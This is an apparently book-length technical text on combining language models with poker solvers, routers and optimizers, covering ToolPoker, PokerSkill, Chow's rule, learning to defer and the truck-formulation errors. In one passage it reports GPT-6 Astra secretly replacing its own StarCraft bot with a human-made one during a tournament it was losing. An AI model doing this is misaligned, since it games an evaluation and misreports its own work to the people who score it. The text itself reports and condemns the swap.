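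An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it isn't always the most profitable. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins an average of 0.25 per round, while the equilibrium mix averages zero. Equilibrium play in poker wins money from opponents who make outright expected-value mistakes, but it doesn't adapt to exploit their habits.

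Playing to exploit an opponent carries its own risk. A player who chooses paper to beat an opponent's habitual rock loses if the opponent switches to scissors. Li's review of earlier research recommends the most profitable response when the player has an accurate model of the opponent, and equilibrium play when there is no useful model. A hybrid system that has seen only 50 of an opponent's hands is usually much closer to having no useful model.

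With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy may not limit a player's losses. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who is alone in their choice pays the other two $1 each. If everyone flips a fair coin, each player breaks even on average, and no player can gain if only they change strategy. But if two players always choose heads, the third player's coin lands on tails half the time, and they pay $2 each time it does. The third player loses an average of $1 a round while following an equilibrium strategy. This can happen without collusion if the other two simply have the same habit. CFR can still produce strong programs for multiplayer poker, but developers have to test them to show that they are strong.

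The guarantee also weakens when the solver works on a simplified game, because even an exact equilibrium of that game can still be exploited in the real one. The game tree of two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁴ positions, so solvers group similar hands together and allow only a few bet sizes. Suppose the pot holds $100 and the simplified game has only $50 bets, which the equilibrium player calls two times in three. If the solver treats a real $100 bet as a $50 bet, it keeps calling at that rate, although the right rate is one in two. An opponent who makes the $100 bet only with winning hands then collects an average of $167 instead of $150.

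### ToolPoker: a small model with a poker solver

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (ICLR 2026), Dai, Lin and colleagues connected a language model to a game solver in a system called ToolPoker. They tested it on limit hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed, and on Leduc hold'em, a toy version with six cards.

They first looked at how language models fail without help, and describe three flaws:

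- **Rules of thumb:** the models judged hands by their general appearance and rarely worked out the odds or what the opponent might hold.
- **Wrong facts:** Qwen2.5-3B called the two of clubs and the ten of hearts a "suited connector", which means neighbouring cards of the same suit. They are neither.
- **Acting against their own reasoning:** GPT-4o argued that a king and a ten were too weak to play for profit, then concluded that the best decision was to call, and then folded.

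Another language model scored samples of the reasoning from 0 to 2 for each flaw. The strongest model tested, o4-mini, scored between 1.57 and 1.88 in limit hold'em. The models generally scored best on matching their action to their reasoning, and most of their problems came earlier, in the facts and the strategy.

Dai and colleagues then tried training a model to play without a solver. They took Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had it imitate 5,000 expert-style examples, and then rewarded it using a solver's regrets. Its average result in limit hold'em improved from −121.6 chips to −77.6. The model learned to sound like a professional but still couldn't do the calculations. Its score for principled reasoning rose from 1.00 to 1.88, while its score for factual accuracy rose only from 0.87 to 1.12.

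ToolPoker gives the model a single tool that returns the solver's recommended action, the chance of winning and the hands each player is likely to hold, all in one request. Calling a separate tool for each and combining the answers would give the model more chances to make mistakes. In Leduc hold'em, with the same model and solver, ToolPoker averaged +6.8 chips and a version with separate tools averaged +0.5.

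In training, the model first imitated 5,000 worked examples in which a program had inserted the tool requests and their results. It then practised on situations from a set of 400,000, which came from games between a solver and a player who acted at random. It received a reward of +1 for choosing the solver's action and −1 for any other, with further rewards for using the right format and making tool requests that ran successfully.

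In the tests, each pair of players played 50 deals and then replayed them with the seats switched. The table shows the total chips won or lost over these 100 games of limit hold'em, with a big blind of two chips.

| Opponent | Qwen2.5-7B alone | With ToolPoker |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP (learns by playing itself) | −53.5 | +60.5 |
| DQN (learns from rewards) | −188.0 | +63.0 |
| DMC (learns by playing itself) | −144.0 | +61.5 |
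| DeepCFR (solver-based) | −101.0 | −5.0 |
| Average | −121.6 | +45.0 |

In big blinds per hundred hands, the average went from −60.8 to +22.5. The improvement is probably real, because the model did better against all four opponents here and all four in Leduc hold'em. Its exact size is much less certain. A hundred games is a short match, and five chips is less than many single pots, so the result against DeepCFR doesn't show which of the two is stronger. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) shows how misleading such matches can be. Over 100 hands of no-limit hold'em against Slumbot, the tiny model Qwen3-4B won 1.5 big blinds per hand and GPT-5 lost 0.7. The test program couldn't read 79 of the small model's 258 replies, and checked or called on its behalf. (No-limit results vary more than limit ones, and ToolPoker's switched seats remove some of the luck, but the same caution applies.)

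The reward for agreeing with the solver was essential. Without it, the model still had access to the solver but lost 54.5 chips to the solver-based opponent in Leduc hold'em, not much better than the 68.5 it lost before any training. Giving a model access to a solver may therefore achieve very little if the model doesn't follow the solver's answer.

But agreement is an imperfect target, because the reward is −1 for any mismatch, whether harmless or disastrous. Rewarding agreement can also discourage mixing. If the solver calls two times in three, a model that always calls will match a random draw of the solver's action 67% of the time, compared with only 56% for a model that mixes correctly. This second problem disappears if the tool returns the same action that the reward checks, because the model can copy it.

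The obvious comparison for a builder is a solver that plays its chosen actions directly, without a language model. ToolPoker lost slightly to the solver-based opponents in both games. Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the model, which sometimes entered the game into the solver incorrectly or didn't follow the solver's answer. There is no sign that the model improved on the solver's choices, but it did add a readable explanation of each one, which is useful only if someone needs it.

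Dai and colleagues also adapted the system to three-player Leduc hold'em. It won 30.8 chips, while GPT-4.1-mini won 5.9 and the original Qwen2.5-7B lost 36.7. This is a good result, but both opponents were weak, and the equilibrium guarantee no longer holds with three players.

### PokerSkill: expert rules instead of a solver

PokerSkill, the method that Li and colleagues tested against GTO Wizard AI, uses no solver during play. Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, then sorts the situation into categories written by experienced players, which cover 23 classes of hand and about 60 patterns of betting. The code gives the language model only the advice for that situation and a short list of reasonable actions. A final check ensures that the model's choice is legal.

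The method includes a budget for each hand. A pair made with the highest shared card can usually bet in two rounds and call in three, while a middling pair can call in only one or two. Each bet uses some of the budget, and larger bets use more. When the budget runs out, the code removes further betting or calling from the list of options. This keeps the model's decisions consistent from one round to the next, which is difficult if it treats every decision as new.

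| Player | Alone (bb/100) | With the rules (bb/100) | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 | 49% |

The rules alone, with a program that always took the first action on the list, lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 unaided. GPT-5.5 and the rules together lost less than half as much, so each must contribute something the other lacks. But always taking the first action is crude, and comparing against a program that chose better might show that the model contributes less.

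The gains for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are each a little over twice their standard error, which makes them fairly convincing. The gain for Claude Opus 4.7 is about 1.2 times its standard error and could be luck. The test also doesn't measure the effect of each part of the method separately. Some of the gain may come from having code read the cards, since models sometimes misread them. Claude Opus 4.6 once described a king and a queen when it held a four and a seven.

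The "solver-free" rules are partly a summary of what solvers had already worked out. The experts had studied solver results for years, and their tables for the first round of betting show how often to take each action with each hand. Experts might not be able to write such good rules in a field where nobody has solved similar problems.

PokerSkill's scores can't be compared directly with ToolPoker's because the games and opponents are different. The designs also fail differently, since ToolPoker depends on the model copying an answer, while PokerSkill removes many of the worst options and lets the model choose among the rest. PokerSkill's best result was still a loss to GTO Wizard AI, and the model cost about 30 cents a hand to run.

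### Programs that models write themselves

A model can also write the tool itself. In Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues' *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, each model writes a poker program, revises it over five stages and enters it in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet came first, and the better programs tended to play a balanced or aggressive style. The finished program makes its decisions without the language model, so it is quick and cheap to run over thousands of hands. But, like the models' Elo ratings, the ranking doesn't show how the programs would do against an established solver, and there is no equilibrium guarantee with six players.

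Writing a new program for two-player hold'em makes little sense except as a test of the model. *CodeClash* (2025), which uses the same poker engine, describes the game as solved or nearly solved.

Custom code is more useful where no established tool exists. In September 2026, Jacopo Attolini shared a bot for Balatro, a poker-like video game, that combines GPT-6 Astra with numerical tools in Python. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake*, it has beaten what many players consider the hardest combination of settings. Balatro is a single-player game, so there is no opponent to exploit a predictable strategy. Its rules fix what each play scores, so it makes sense to calculate scores in code and leave longer-term planning to the model. Attolini first said that the bot won "reliably", then changed this to "repeatedly". Several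 wins show that the bot can succeed, but its success rate is unknown without the number of attempts.

When a model writes its own tool, its submission also needs to be checked. Kotzer (2026), in *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament*, reports on a contest between AI-written and human-written programs for the strategy game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra was losing and replaced its program with one that people had made. This was cheating, and it would have made the score worthless as a measure of the model's programming. In ordinary work, replacing weak new code with a proven program is often the right decision, if the model has permission and says what it has done.

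### Solver, rules or custom code

An established solver is usually the best choice when the problem fits a standard form, as hiring vans, scheduling shifts and two-player poker do, and the system can supply the data. Years of use have exposed many of the solver's bugs, and an optimizer can report how far its plan might be from the best one. Even a model that could write its own branch-and-bound program will normally do better to formulate the problem for an existing one. The model may still formulate the problem wrongly, and a better solver doesn't reduce that risk.

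Written rules suit decisions where a solver is unavailable or too slow, and where experts largely agree on what to do. People can read them, debate them and change one without retraining anything. The rules become harder to maintain as exceptions multiply, and they give no bound on the loss in situations they don't cover. Before adding a language model, a builder should measure how the rules perform alone, as Li and colleagues did, because if they already meet the target, the model only adds expense.

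Custom code suits problems with exact rules but no ready-made tool, such as the scoring in Balatro or a company's unusual contract terms. The builder can test it on cases small enough to solve by listing every possibility. In the van problem, the builder can compare the code's answer with all 28 combinations of up to six vans. The right answer there is five large vans, and code that doesn't find it shouldn't be trusted on a problem with fifty depots.

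## Deciding which cases to send to a solver

A builder with a suitable solver still has to decide which cases to send to it, which to leave with the general model, and which to send to a person. Sending the solver every case it can handle can raise the expected loss, because the hand-over itself introduces errors.

### The expected-loss rule

A solver corrects most of a model's miscalculations but few of its misreadings, so the rule has to count the errors that stay as well as those that the hand-over removes or adds. For any type of case, three probabilities matter:

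- *R*, the chance that the model alone is wrong and the hybrid system is right (an error removed);
- *S*, the chance that both are wrong (an error that stays);
- *A*, the chance that only the hybrid system is wrong (an error added).

Suppose an error costs *L* when the model works alone and *L′* in the hybrid system, and delegation has a running cost of *k* per case. The expected loss is (*R* + *S*) × *L* without the solver and (*S* + *A*) × *L′* + *k* with it. Delegation therefore pays when

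*R* × *L* > *A* × *L′* + *S* × (*L′* − *L*) + *k*.

The left side is the expected loss removed, and the right side is the expected loss added plus the running cost. The term with *S* is easy to overlook. If people check an answer less carefully because a solver produced it, every surviving error causes a larger loss, including misreadings the model would have made anyway.

The running cost includes retries and human reviews as well as computing time. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, multiplies the cost of a retry or review by the probability that it is needed. If an attempt costs $0.40, 10% of cases need a second attempt and 3% need a $50 review, the average is $0.40 + $0.04 + $1.50 = $1.94 per case, most of it for human review.

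### A hybrid system that errs less and loses more

In an invented example, a model working alone gets 10% of decisions wrong and each error costs $1,000, so its expected loss is 0.10 × $1,000 = $100 per case.

The firm then adds a solver. The router misses 5% of cases, which stay with the model, where the error rate is still 10%. The model silently misformulates 6% of the cases that reach the solver. It misreports the result in 1% of the cases it formulates correctly. An error on the solver route costs $2,000, because users check those answers less.

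| Source of error | Share of all cases | Cost per error | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not routed, model wrong | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% | $1,000 | $5.00 |
| Wrong formulation | 0.95 × 0.06 = 5.7% | $2,000 | $114.00 |
| Right formulation, wrong report | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.01 = 0.893% | $2,000 | $17.86 |
| Total | 7.093% | | $136.86 |

The hybrid system makes fewer errors than the model alone, 7.1% instead of 10%, but it loses more per case, about $136.9 instead of $100. Someone who counted only correct answers would have chosen it. If errors on the solver route also cost $1,000, the loss would be $70.9, so the careless checking causes the higher loss. Better formulation would also help, since the hybrid system would lose the same amount as the model alone if about 4% of formulations were wrong.

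Now suppose a check catches half of the wrong formulations, and a person decides those cases correctly for $50 each. The wrong formulations it misses cost 0.95 × 0.03 × $2,000 = $57.00 per case, and the reviews cost 0.95 × 0.03 × $50 = $1.43. The total is $5.00 + $57.00 + $1.43 + $17.86, or about $81.30. This is about $18.70 less than the cost of using the model alone, so the firm should pay at most that much per case for the solver, the check and the delay.

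The example assumes that the solver is always right when the formulation is right, and that the cases not sent to the solver are no harder than the others. It also assumes that every wrong formulation or report leads to a wrong decision. This last assumption is pessimistic, since a wrong input often leaves the best choice unchanged.

This example optimistically assumes that the check raises no false alarms. If it also stopped 10% of the correct formulations, the loss would rise only to about $84.0, but the reviewer would receive 11.8% of all cases instead of 2.9%. The system also makes sense only if the reviewer's time is scarce. Otherwise the firm should drop both the model and the solver, because a reviewer who is always right for $50 a case would cost less than the system's $81.3.

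### Chow's rule: more at stake, more confidence needed

Averages show whether delegation is worthwhile for a class of cases, but deciding case by case requires an estimate of how likely the model is to be right about each one. Chow worked out the basic rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that could either label an input or reject it and leave it to someone else.

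Let an error cost 1 and a rejection cost *c*. If *p* is the probability of the likeliest label, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The system should therefore

answer if *p* > 1 − *c*, and otherwise reject.

At *c* = 0.2, the system answers when its confidence is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, so the router only needs to know whether it is above 80%. The cost of rejection can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

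DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, express the rule in money. A model should act on its own answer only if its chance of being right is at least

1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error).

If a reviewer costs $50, the confidence threshold is 50% when an error costs $100, 95% when it costs $1,000 and 99.5% when it costs $10,000. The model and its confidence may be the same in all three cases.

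A router that uses only confidence can send the wrong cases to a solver. Suppose a model is 98% sure of a decision where an error costs $20,000, and 60% sure of one where an error costs $100. The expected losses are $400 and $40. A $50 review is therefore worth paying for only on the first decision, but a rule based on confidence alone would review the second.

The model's probability estimates also have to be accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If the threshold is 95% and the model overstates its chance of being right by ten points, it acts on cases where its true chance is only 85%. With $1,000 at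 stake, it accepts an expected loss of $150 to avoid a $50 review. A builder can correct some of this error by checking in the baseline data how often the model was right when it reported 95%.

### Learning to defer: comparing the two routes

Chow's rule charges a known price for a rejection. But the solver route can itself be wrong, and its error rate varies with the case. Learning to defer takes this into account. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem, in which a model either predicts or passes the case to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as the average of

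[model wrong] × [case kept] + [expert wrong] × [case deferred],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The best policy is to defer when

P(expert right | case) ≥ P(model right | case).

If consulting the expert carries a fee, the expert must be better by at least that much. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the same condition for numerical predictions, where the expected reduction in loss must exceed the fee.

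For a hybrid system, the expert is the whole solver route, including the formulation and the report. In the unchecked version of the invented example, that route is wrong on 6.94% of the cases it receives, an expected loss of $138.80. Sending a case there pays only if the model alone would lose more than that, which happens when its chance of being right is below 86.1%. Sending only those cases could make even the unchecked system worthwhile. (The calculation assumes that the solver route does equally well on them. It may do worse, because a problem that is hard to read is also hard to formulate.)

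Mozannar and Sontag also show how to train a router. The system loss jumps between 0 and 1, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so they add "defer" to the list of possible labels and use a smoother loss:

−log(score of the correct label) − [expert right] × log(score of "defer").

Training always raises the score of the correct label. It raises the score of "defer" only on examples that the expert got right, so the router learns where the expert is reliable.

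*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports that it often works well to pass a case to the next model whenever the current one has low confidence. Better rules help most when the next model is a specialist, when the training labels contain errors, or when the cases have changed since training. Solvers are extreme specialists, so a model's confidence alone isn't enough to decide whether to use one. For example, a model might be equally unsure how to play a poker hand and whether a supplier is honest, but a poker solver can help only with the hand.

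Routers also lack half of the data they need, because each case goes to either the model or the solver and nobody sees how the other would have answered. Sending a small random sample of cases to both provides the missing answers for comparison.

### Fixed rules and trained routers

The simplest router is a fixed list that sends dose questions to the dose calculator and delivery plans to the optimizer. People can read and test the list, and it treats the same request the same way every time. It fails when someone phrases a request in a way its author didn't foresee. A second option is a trained router, which learns the categories from labelled examples. A third is to describe the tools to the general model and let it decide when to call one.

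Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, compared all three with the same solvers on 100 questions, 25 each in arithmetic, algebra, logic and school word problems. Arithmetic, algebra and logic each had an exact solver, while the word problems stayed with Phi-4-mini, a language model small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. Their trained router converts each question into a short string of symbols, such as "number", "operator" or "name", and follows a simple state machine that it learned with the help of 40 labelled questions.

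| Router | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained router | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model's own tool calls | 95% | 76% | 59% |

The model often failed to call the logic engine, and it wrote algebra requests that the solver couldn't parse. It was also slow, averaging 16.4 seconds per question, because every request went through the language model first. With either of the other routers, the solvers answered these three types in 1 to 11 milliseconds.

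The abstract gives a larger gap, 98.3% for the trained router against 58.7% for the model's own calls, but part of it comes from longer reasoning on the word problems rather than from routing. The 98.3% comes from a version allowed up to 512 tokens for that reasoning. With 30 tokens, the trained router scored 78.0% overall.

This was an easy routing test, because each type of question came from its own dataset and looked quite different from the others. A leading model would also make far fewer mistakes in its tool calls than Phi-4-mini. The result supports using fixed rules where the types of decision are few and distinct, as in many businesses. It is weak evidence about requests that mix several types.

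In an earlier version of the system, Sadhu and colleagues added a component that flagged low-confidence answers. It flagged them accurately, yet the overall score stayed at 70.7%, because the system had no better way to answer the flagged questions.

Choosing between similar solvers is harder. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), a language model with a set of decision rules chose among three logic programs and made the intended choice in 86.0% of 500 cases. It made the intended choice every time on two of the five problem sets, but the published figures imply only 53% on the simplest set, which involves chains of if-then rules. Some of the unintended choices may have been harmless, since a more general logic program can often solve a simple chain.

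A trained router can also end up rarely using most of its options. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes one method that sent 99.6% of exam questions to a single language model, although smaller, cheaper models would have been good enough for 17.8% of them. Overall accuracy may still look fine when this happens, so a builder should also check what share of cases goes to each route.

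The rules should come from evidence about where solvers help. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that a solver helped with problems that had many combinations to search but needed little unstated reasoning, such as zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house. Given one worked example, the small model CodeLlama-13B with a solver beat GPT-4o on the difficult puzzles. On short chains of deduction, GPT-4o did better by itself. Stronger models will have moved that boundary, so the rules need retesting when the model changes.

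### When the model chooses whether to call a tool

Whether a model needs a calculator depends on the model as well as the question. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models try 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times each without a calculator. They counted the calculator as necessary for a model on any problem it got wrong at least once. They then offered the models the calculator and recorded which problems each one used it for.

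| Model | Needed, not called | Called, not needed | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar totals, but their mistakes have very different consequences. Qwen3-8B mostly made unnecessary calls to the calculator, which take almost no time or money. Llama-3.1-8B skipped the calculator on 74% of the problems where it needed it. A missed call doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because a problem counted as needing the calculator if the model failed it even once in ten attempts, but a missed call usually does more harm than an unnecessary one. Unnecessary calls would matter more with a slow commercial optimizer in place of the calculator.

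Cheng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed a calculator. They used the prediction to force or block each call. On new problems, the mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The information was therefore present inside the models but had too little influence on their calls. The method requires access to a model's internals.

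Changing the instructions is easier but less precise. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six open models on tasks that ranged from trivial to practically impossible without a tool. By default, the models called tools too often, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling a model that tools were expensive reduced necessary calls as well as wasteful ones. For Qwen3-4B, cutting an average of one call per task would lower accuracy by 17.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to reason first about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy dropped from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it often wrote that it would call a tool and then did not call one.

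Models also call tools that can't help. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models called a tool in 19.8% of tests where every available tool was irrelevant, and open models did so in up to 37.5%. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), which tested six open models, includes a case where a model called a tool although the user hadn't supplied the required information. If a model makes up an input for a solver, the solver can return a wrong answer with no warning.

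Even a relevant tool can lower a model's score. In a separate paper with the same main title, *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared never using the tool, always using it and letting the model choose. One of their tests used the large-number word problems from the PAL experiments. When Llama-3.2-3B could choose, it called the calculator on 97% of the problems and solved only 2%. When it was limited to calling the calculator on 20% of them, it solved 14%. Mistral-Small-3.1 chose to call the calculator on 5% of the problems and solved 51%. When a trained controller made it call the calculator on 43% of them, it solved 43%. The models could write only 512 tokens per answer, which may have hurt them when they also had to handle a tool's output.

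The same study also tested the stronger GPT-5.5. On questions that called for web search, it scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Taking the better of the no-search and always-search answers to each question would have scored 0.94. No router could achieve all of that gain, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so some of the gain is luck. Still, searching helped on some questions and hurt on others, and letting the model choose when to search captured almost none of the benefit.

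Wu and colleagues were better at predicting whether a model would fail alone than whether a tool would help. Whether the model fails alone depends only on the model and the question, but whether a tool helps also depends on what the tool returns and what the model does with it. In the expected-loss rule, *R* + *S* is therefore easier to estimate than *A*. A router that estimates only the model's chance of failure will send some cases to a solver route that does no better.

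### Too many answers at high risk, too few at low risk

A good router should become more cautious as the consequences of errors get worse. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tests for this by keeping the questions fixed and changing the payoffs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered graduate-level science questions with four options each. The instructions gave the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal (always zero), and asked the model to maximise its score.

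With +1 for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being correct is above 8/9, or about 89%. The models were right on little more than half of the questions, but they refused only 5% to 22%. They still answered most of the questions in the extreme case, where a correct answer scored 0 and a wrong one −1, so answering could never raise the score.

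At the other extreme, where a correct answer scores +8 and a wrong one scores −1, even a blind guess earns (8 − 3) ÷ 4 = +1.25 points on average. The models should have answered every question, but they refused 3% to 6% of them.

The language models could do the arithmetic. When the question was only whether to open one of four boxes for a prize, they reasoned with expected values in 95 of 100 sampled outputs and nearly always made the right choice. On the science questions, they used expected values in 4 of 100. In one of the other 96, the model reported 95% confidence but declined to answer because the possible loss was larger than the possible gain, even though its expected score for answering was 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = +0.55.

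Splitting the decision into three separate requests helped. The model first answered the question, then gave its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. With the +1 and −8 payoffs, the average score of six models on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31. A single prompt that listed the same three steps made almost no difference. Even the improved score is worse than that of a model that refuses every question, which scores zero in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*.

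Those models date from 2024, but newer ones have a similar problem. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, gave 20 recent models 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer, and estimated the cost of an error on each. If a correct answer is worth 1, an error costs *L* and an unnecessary refusal costs *C*, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

(*L* − *C*) ÷ (1 + *L*).

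With *C* = 2, the threshold is 73% for an error cost of 10 and 97% for an error cost of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62.4% of the unanswerable ones, while GPT-5 declined 79.6%, and its overall score was slightly lower than GPT-5's. Lei and colleagues tested four models and found that switching on step-by-step reasoning made all of them better at answering but worse at declining. Language-model judges set the error costs, and their rankings agreed fairly well with people's (a correlation of 0.71).

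DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that a model's willingness to escalate can't be guessed from its size or maker. They told eight models how reliable a prediction was and asked whether to act on it or pass it to a person. GPT-5-mini tended to act once reliability passed about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano once it passed about 91%. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the right threshold is 75%. Telling GPT-5-mini that ratio and allowing it more reasoning raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%.

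They also trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected-cost comparison, after which it made nearly every decision correctly. When they withheld the reliability figure, it generated a made-up one, and its score fell to about 84%. The comparison is one multiplication and a check against the threshold, so a builder can use ordinary code for it instead of the model. The code still needs a good estimate of the probability, and someone has to set the cost of an error.

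### When a case shouldn't go to the solver

Delegation can save at most what the model's own errors cost. If a model gets 10% of decisions wrong and each error costs $5, a perfect solver would save an average of $0.50 per case. That is less than the $1.94 running cost worked out earlier, so all of these cases should stay with the model.

A delivery firm can let an optimizer run overnight on tomorrow's routes, but a dispatcher choosing which ambulance to send has seconds, and a good answer now is worth more than a proven optimum in ten minutes. The value of *k* should include the loss from waiting, which can be far larger than the computing bill.

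Other problems don't fit any solver. A company deciding whether to close a depot can give an optimizer the rents and driving distances, and it will return the cheapest network. If the main concern is that the depot employs half a village, this formulation leaves out the most important part of the decision, but the answer will look just as precise as if nothing were missing. Such a case should go to a person, who could perhaps consider the optimizer's costs along with everything else.

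When the solver or the reviewer can take only some of the cases, those with the largest expected saving should go first. Wu and colleagues found that models are bad at choosing these cases. When the number of calls was limited, the models missed much of the possible gain and often exceeded the limit. Code outside the model can rank the cases and enforce the limit.

A model update can reverse the decision. Suppose that, in the invented example, the update cuts the model's own error rate from 10% to 3% but doesn't improve its formulations. The model alone then loses $30 per case, while the checked hybrid system still loses about $77.8. In practice the formulations would probably improve too, so the builder has to measure both again before changing the route.

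## Writing the problem in the solver's terms

When a router sends a case to a solver, the general model usually has to write the formulation and turn it into code that the solver can run.

Suppose a haulage firm must carry at least 200 tonnes as cheaply as possible. A large truck carries 20 tonnes and costs $900, but only six are available. A small truck carries 8 tonnes and costs $400, and the firm can hire as many as it likes.

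### From a description to solver code

Some systems have the model fill in a template before it writes the code. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, use one with five parts, which for the trucks would read:

- Sets (the kinds of thing involved): large trucks and small trucks.
- Parameters (the known numbers): loads of 20 and 8 tonnes, prices of $900 and $400, a limit of six large trucks, and a job of 200 tonnes.
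- Variables (the quantities to decide): *L* large trucks and *S* small ones, both whole numbers and neither negative.
- Objective: minimise 900*L* + 400*S*.
- Constraints: 20*L* + 8*S* ≥ 200 and *L* ≤ 6.

For the optimizer Gurobi, the model could then write this Python program:

```
from gurobipy import Model, GRB
m = Model()
L = m.addVar(vtype="I", ub=6)
S = m.addVar(vtype="I")
m.setObjective(900*L + 400*S, GRB.MINIMIZE)
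m.addConstr(20*L + 8*S >= 200)
m.optimize()
```

Here `vtype="I"` restricts a variable to whole numbers, and `ub=6` sets its upper limit. The solver returns six large trucks and ten small ones, costing $9,400 in total. Large trucks are cheaper per tonne ($45 against $50), so the plan uses all six, and the small trucks carry the other 80 tonnes.

Without `ub=6`, the program still runs, but the solver returns ten large trucks for $9,000 and reports that the plan is optimal. The plan is optimal for the problem in the code, but the firm can't carry it out. If the firm has already quoted a price based on $9,000, the job will cost it $400 more than it allowed for.

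The description states the limit of six but only implies other rules, such as that the number of trucks must be whole. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, illustrate the task with a power company that chooses which plants to run each hour. The running plants must have enough spare capacity to cover unexpected demand. As printed, however, the formulation counts the capacity of every plant, including any that are switched off. Take two 100-megawatt plants, one running at 95 megawatts and the other off. The formula gives 105 megawatts of reserve, but the running plant can supply only 5 more. Specialists wrote this example, so language models aren't the only ones to make such mistakes.

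Xiao and colleagues also distinguish a concrete formulation, which contains the numbers, from an abstract one, which uses symbols and takes the numbers from a separate source. A firm that plans its trucks every morning needs only one abstract formulation, which an expert can check once. After that, the main daily risk is that the system misreads the new tonnage or prices.

### Five errors in the truck problem

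Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, divide formulation errors into 83 types, which fall into four groups: objective, variables, constraints and code. Five of the types show how differently such errors can turn out in the truck problem. (An index is the label that says which truck type, day or place a number belongs to.)

| Error | Faulty version | What the solver returns |
|---|---|---|
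| Reversed objective | Maximises the cost | No plan, because the cost can grow without limit |
| Missing constraint | Omits the limit of six large trucks | 10 large trucks for $9,000 |
| Wrong unit | Enters the small truck's price in thousands of dollars (0.4) and the large truck's in dollars (900) | 25 small trucks for "$10"; they really cost $10,000 |
| Wrong index | Applies the limit of six to the small trucks | 10 large trucks for $9,000 |
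| Preference treated as a rule | Turns "ideally, keep two large trucks in reserve" into *L* ≤ 4 | 4 large trucks and 15 small ones for $9,600 |

Only the reversed objective produces a warning, partly by luck. If the firm could hire at most 15 small trucks, the solver would return six large trucks and 15 small ones for $11,400 and report the plan as optimal.

A $10 bill for 25 trucks is easy to spot, but most unit errors are less obvious. One OptArgus example multiplies an electricity price per kilowatt-hour by a power in kilowatts but leaves out the length of time. With half-hour periods, this doubles the cost of electricity relative to the plan's other costs.

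Keeping two trucks in reserve adds $200 to the bill. The firm might think that worthwhile, but the faulty formulation imposes the reserve without showing its cost. The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. In another OptArgus example, the level in a chemical tank must never fall below a safety minimum, but the formulation replaces this rule with a penalty for falling short. If the penalty is too low, the cheapest plan is to drain the tank.

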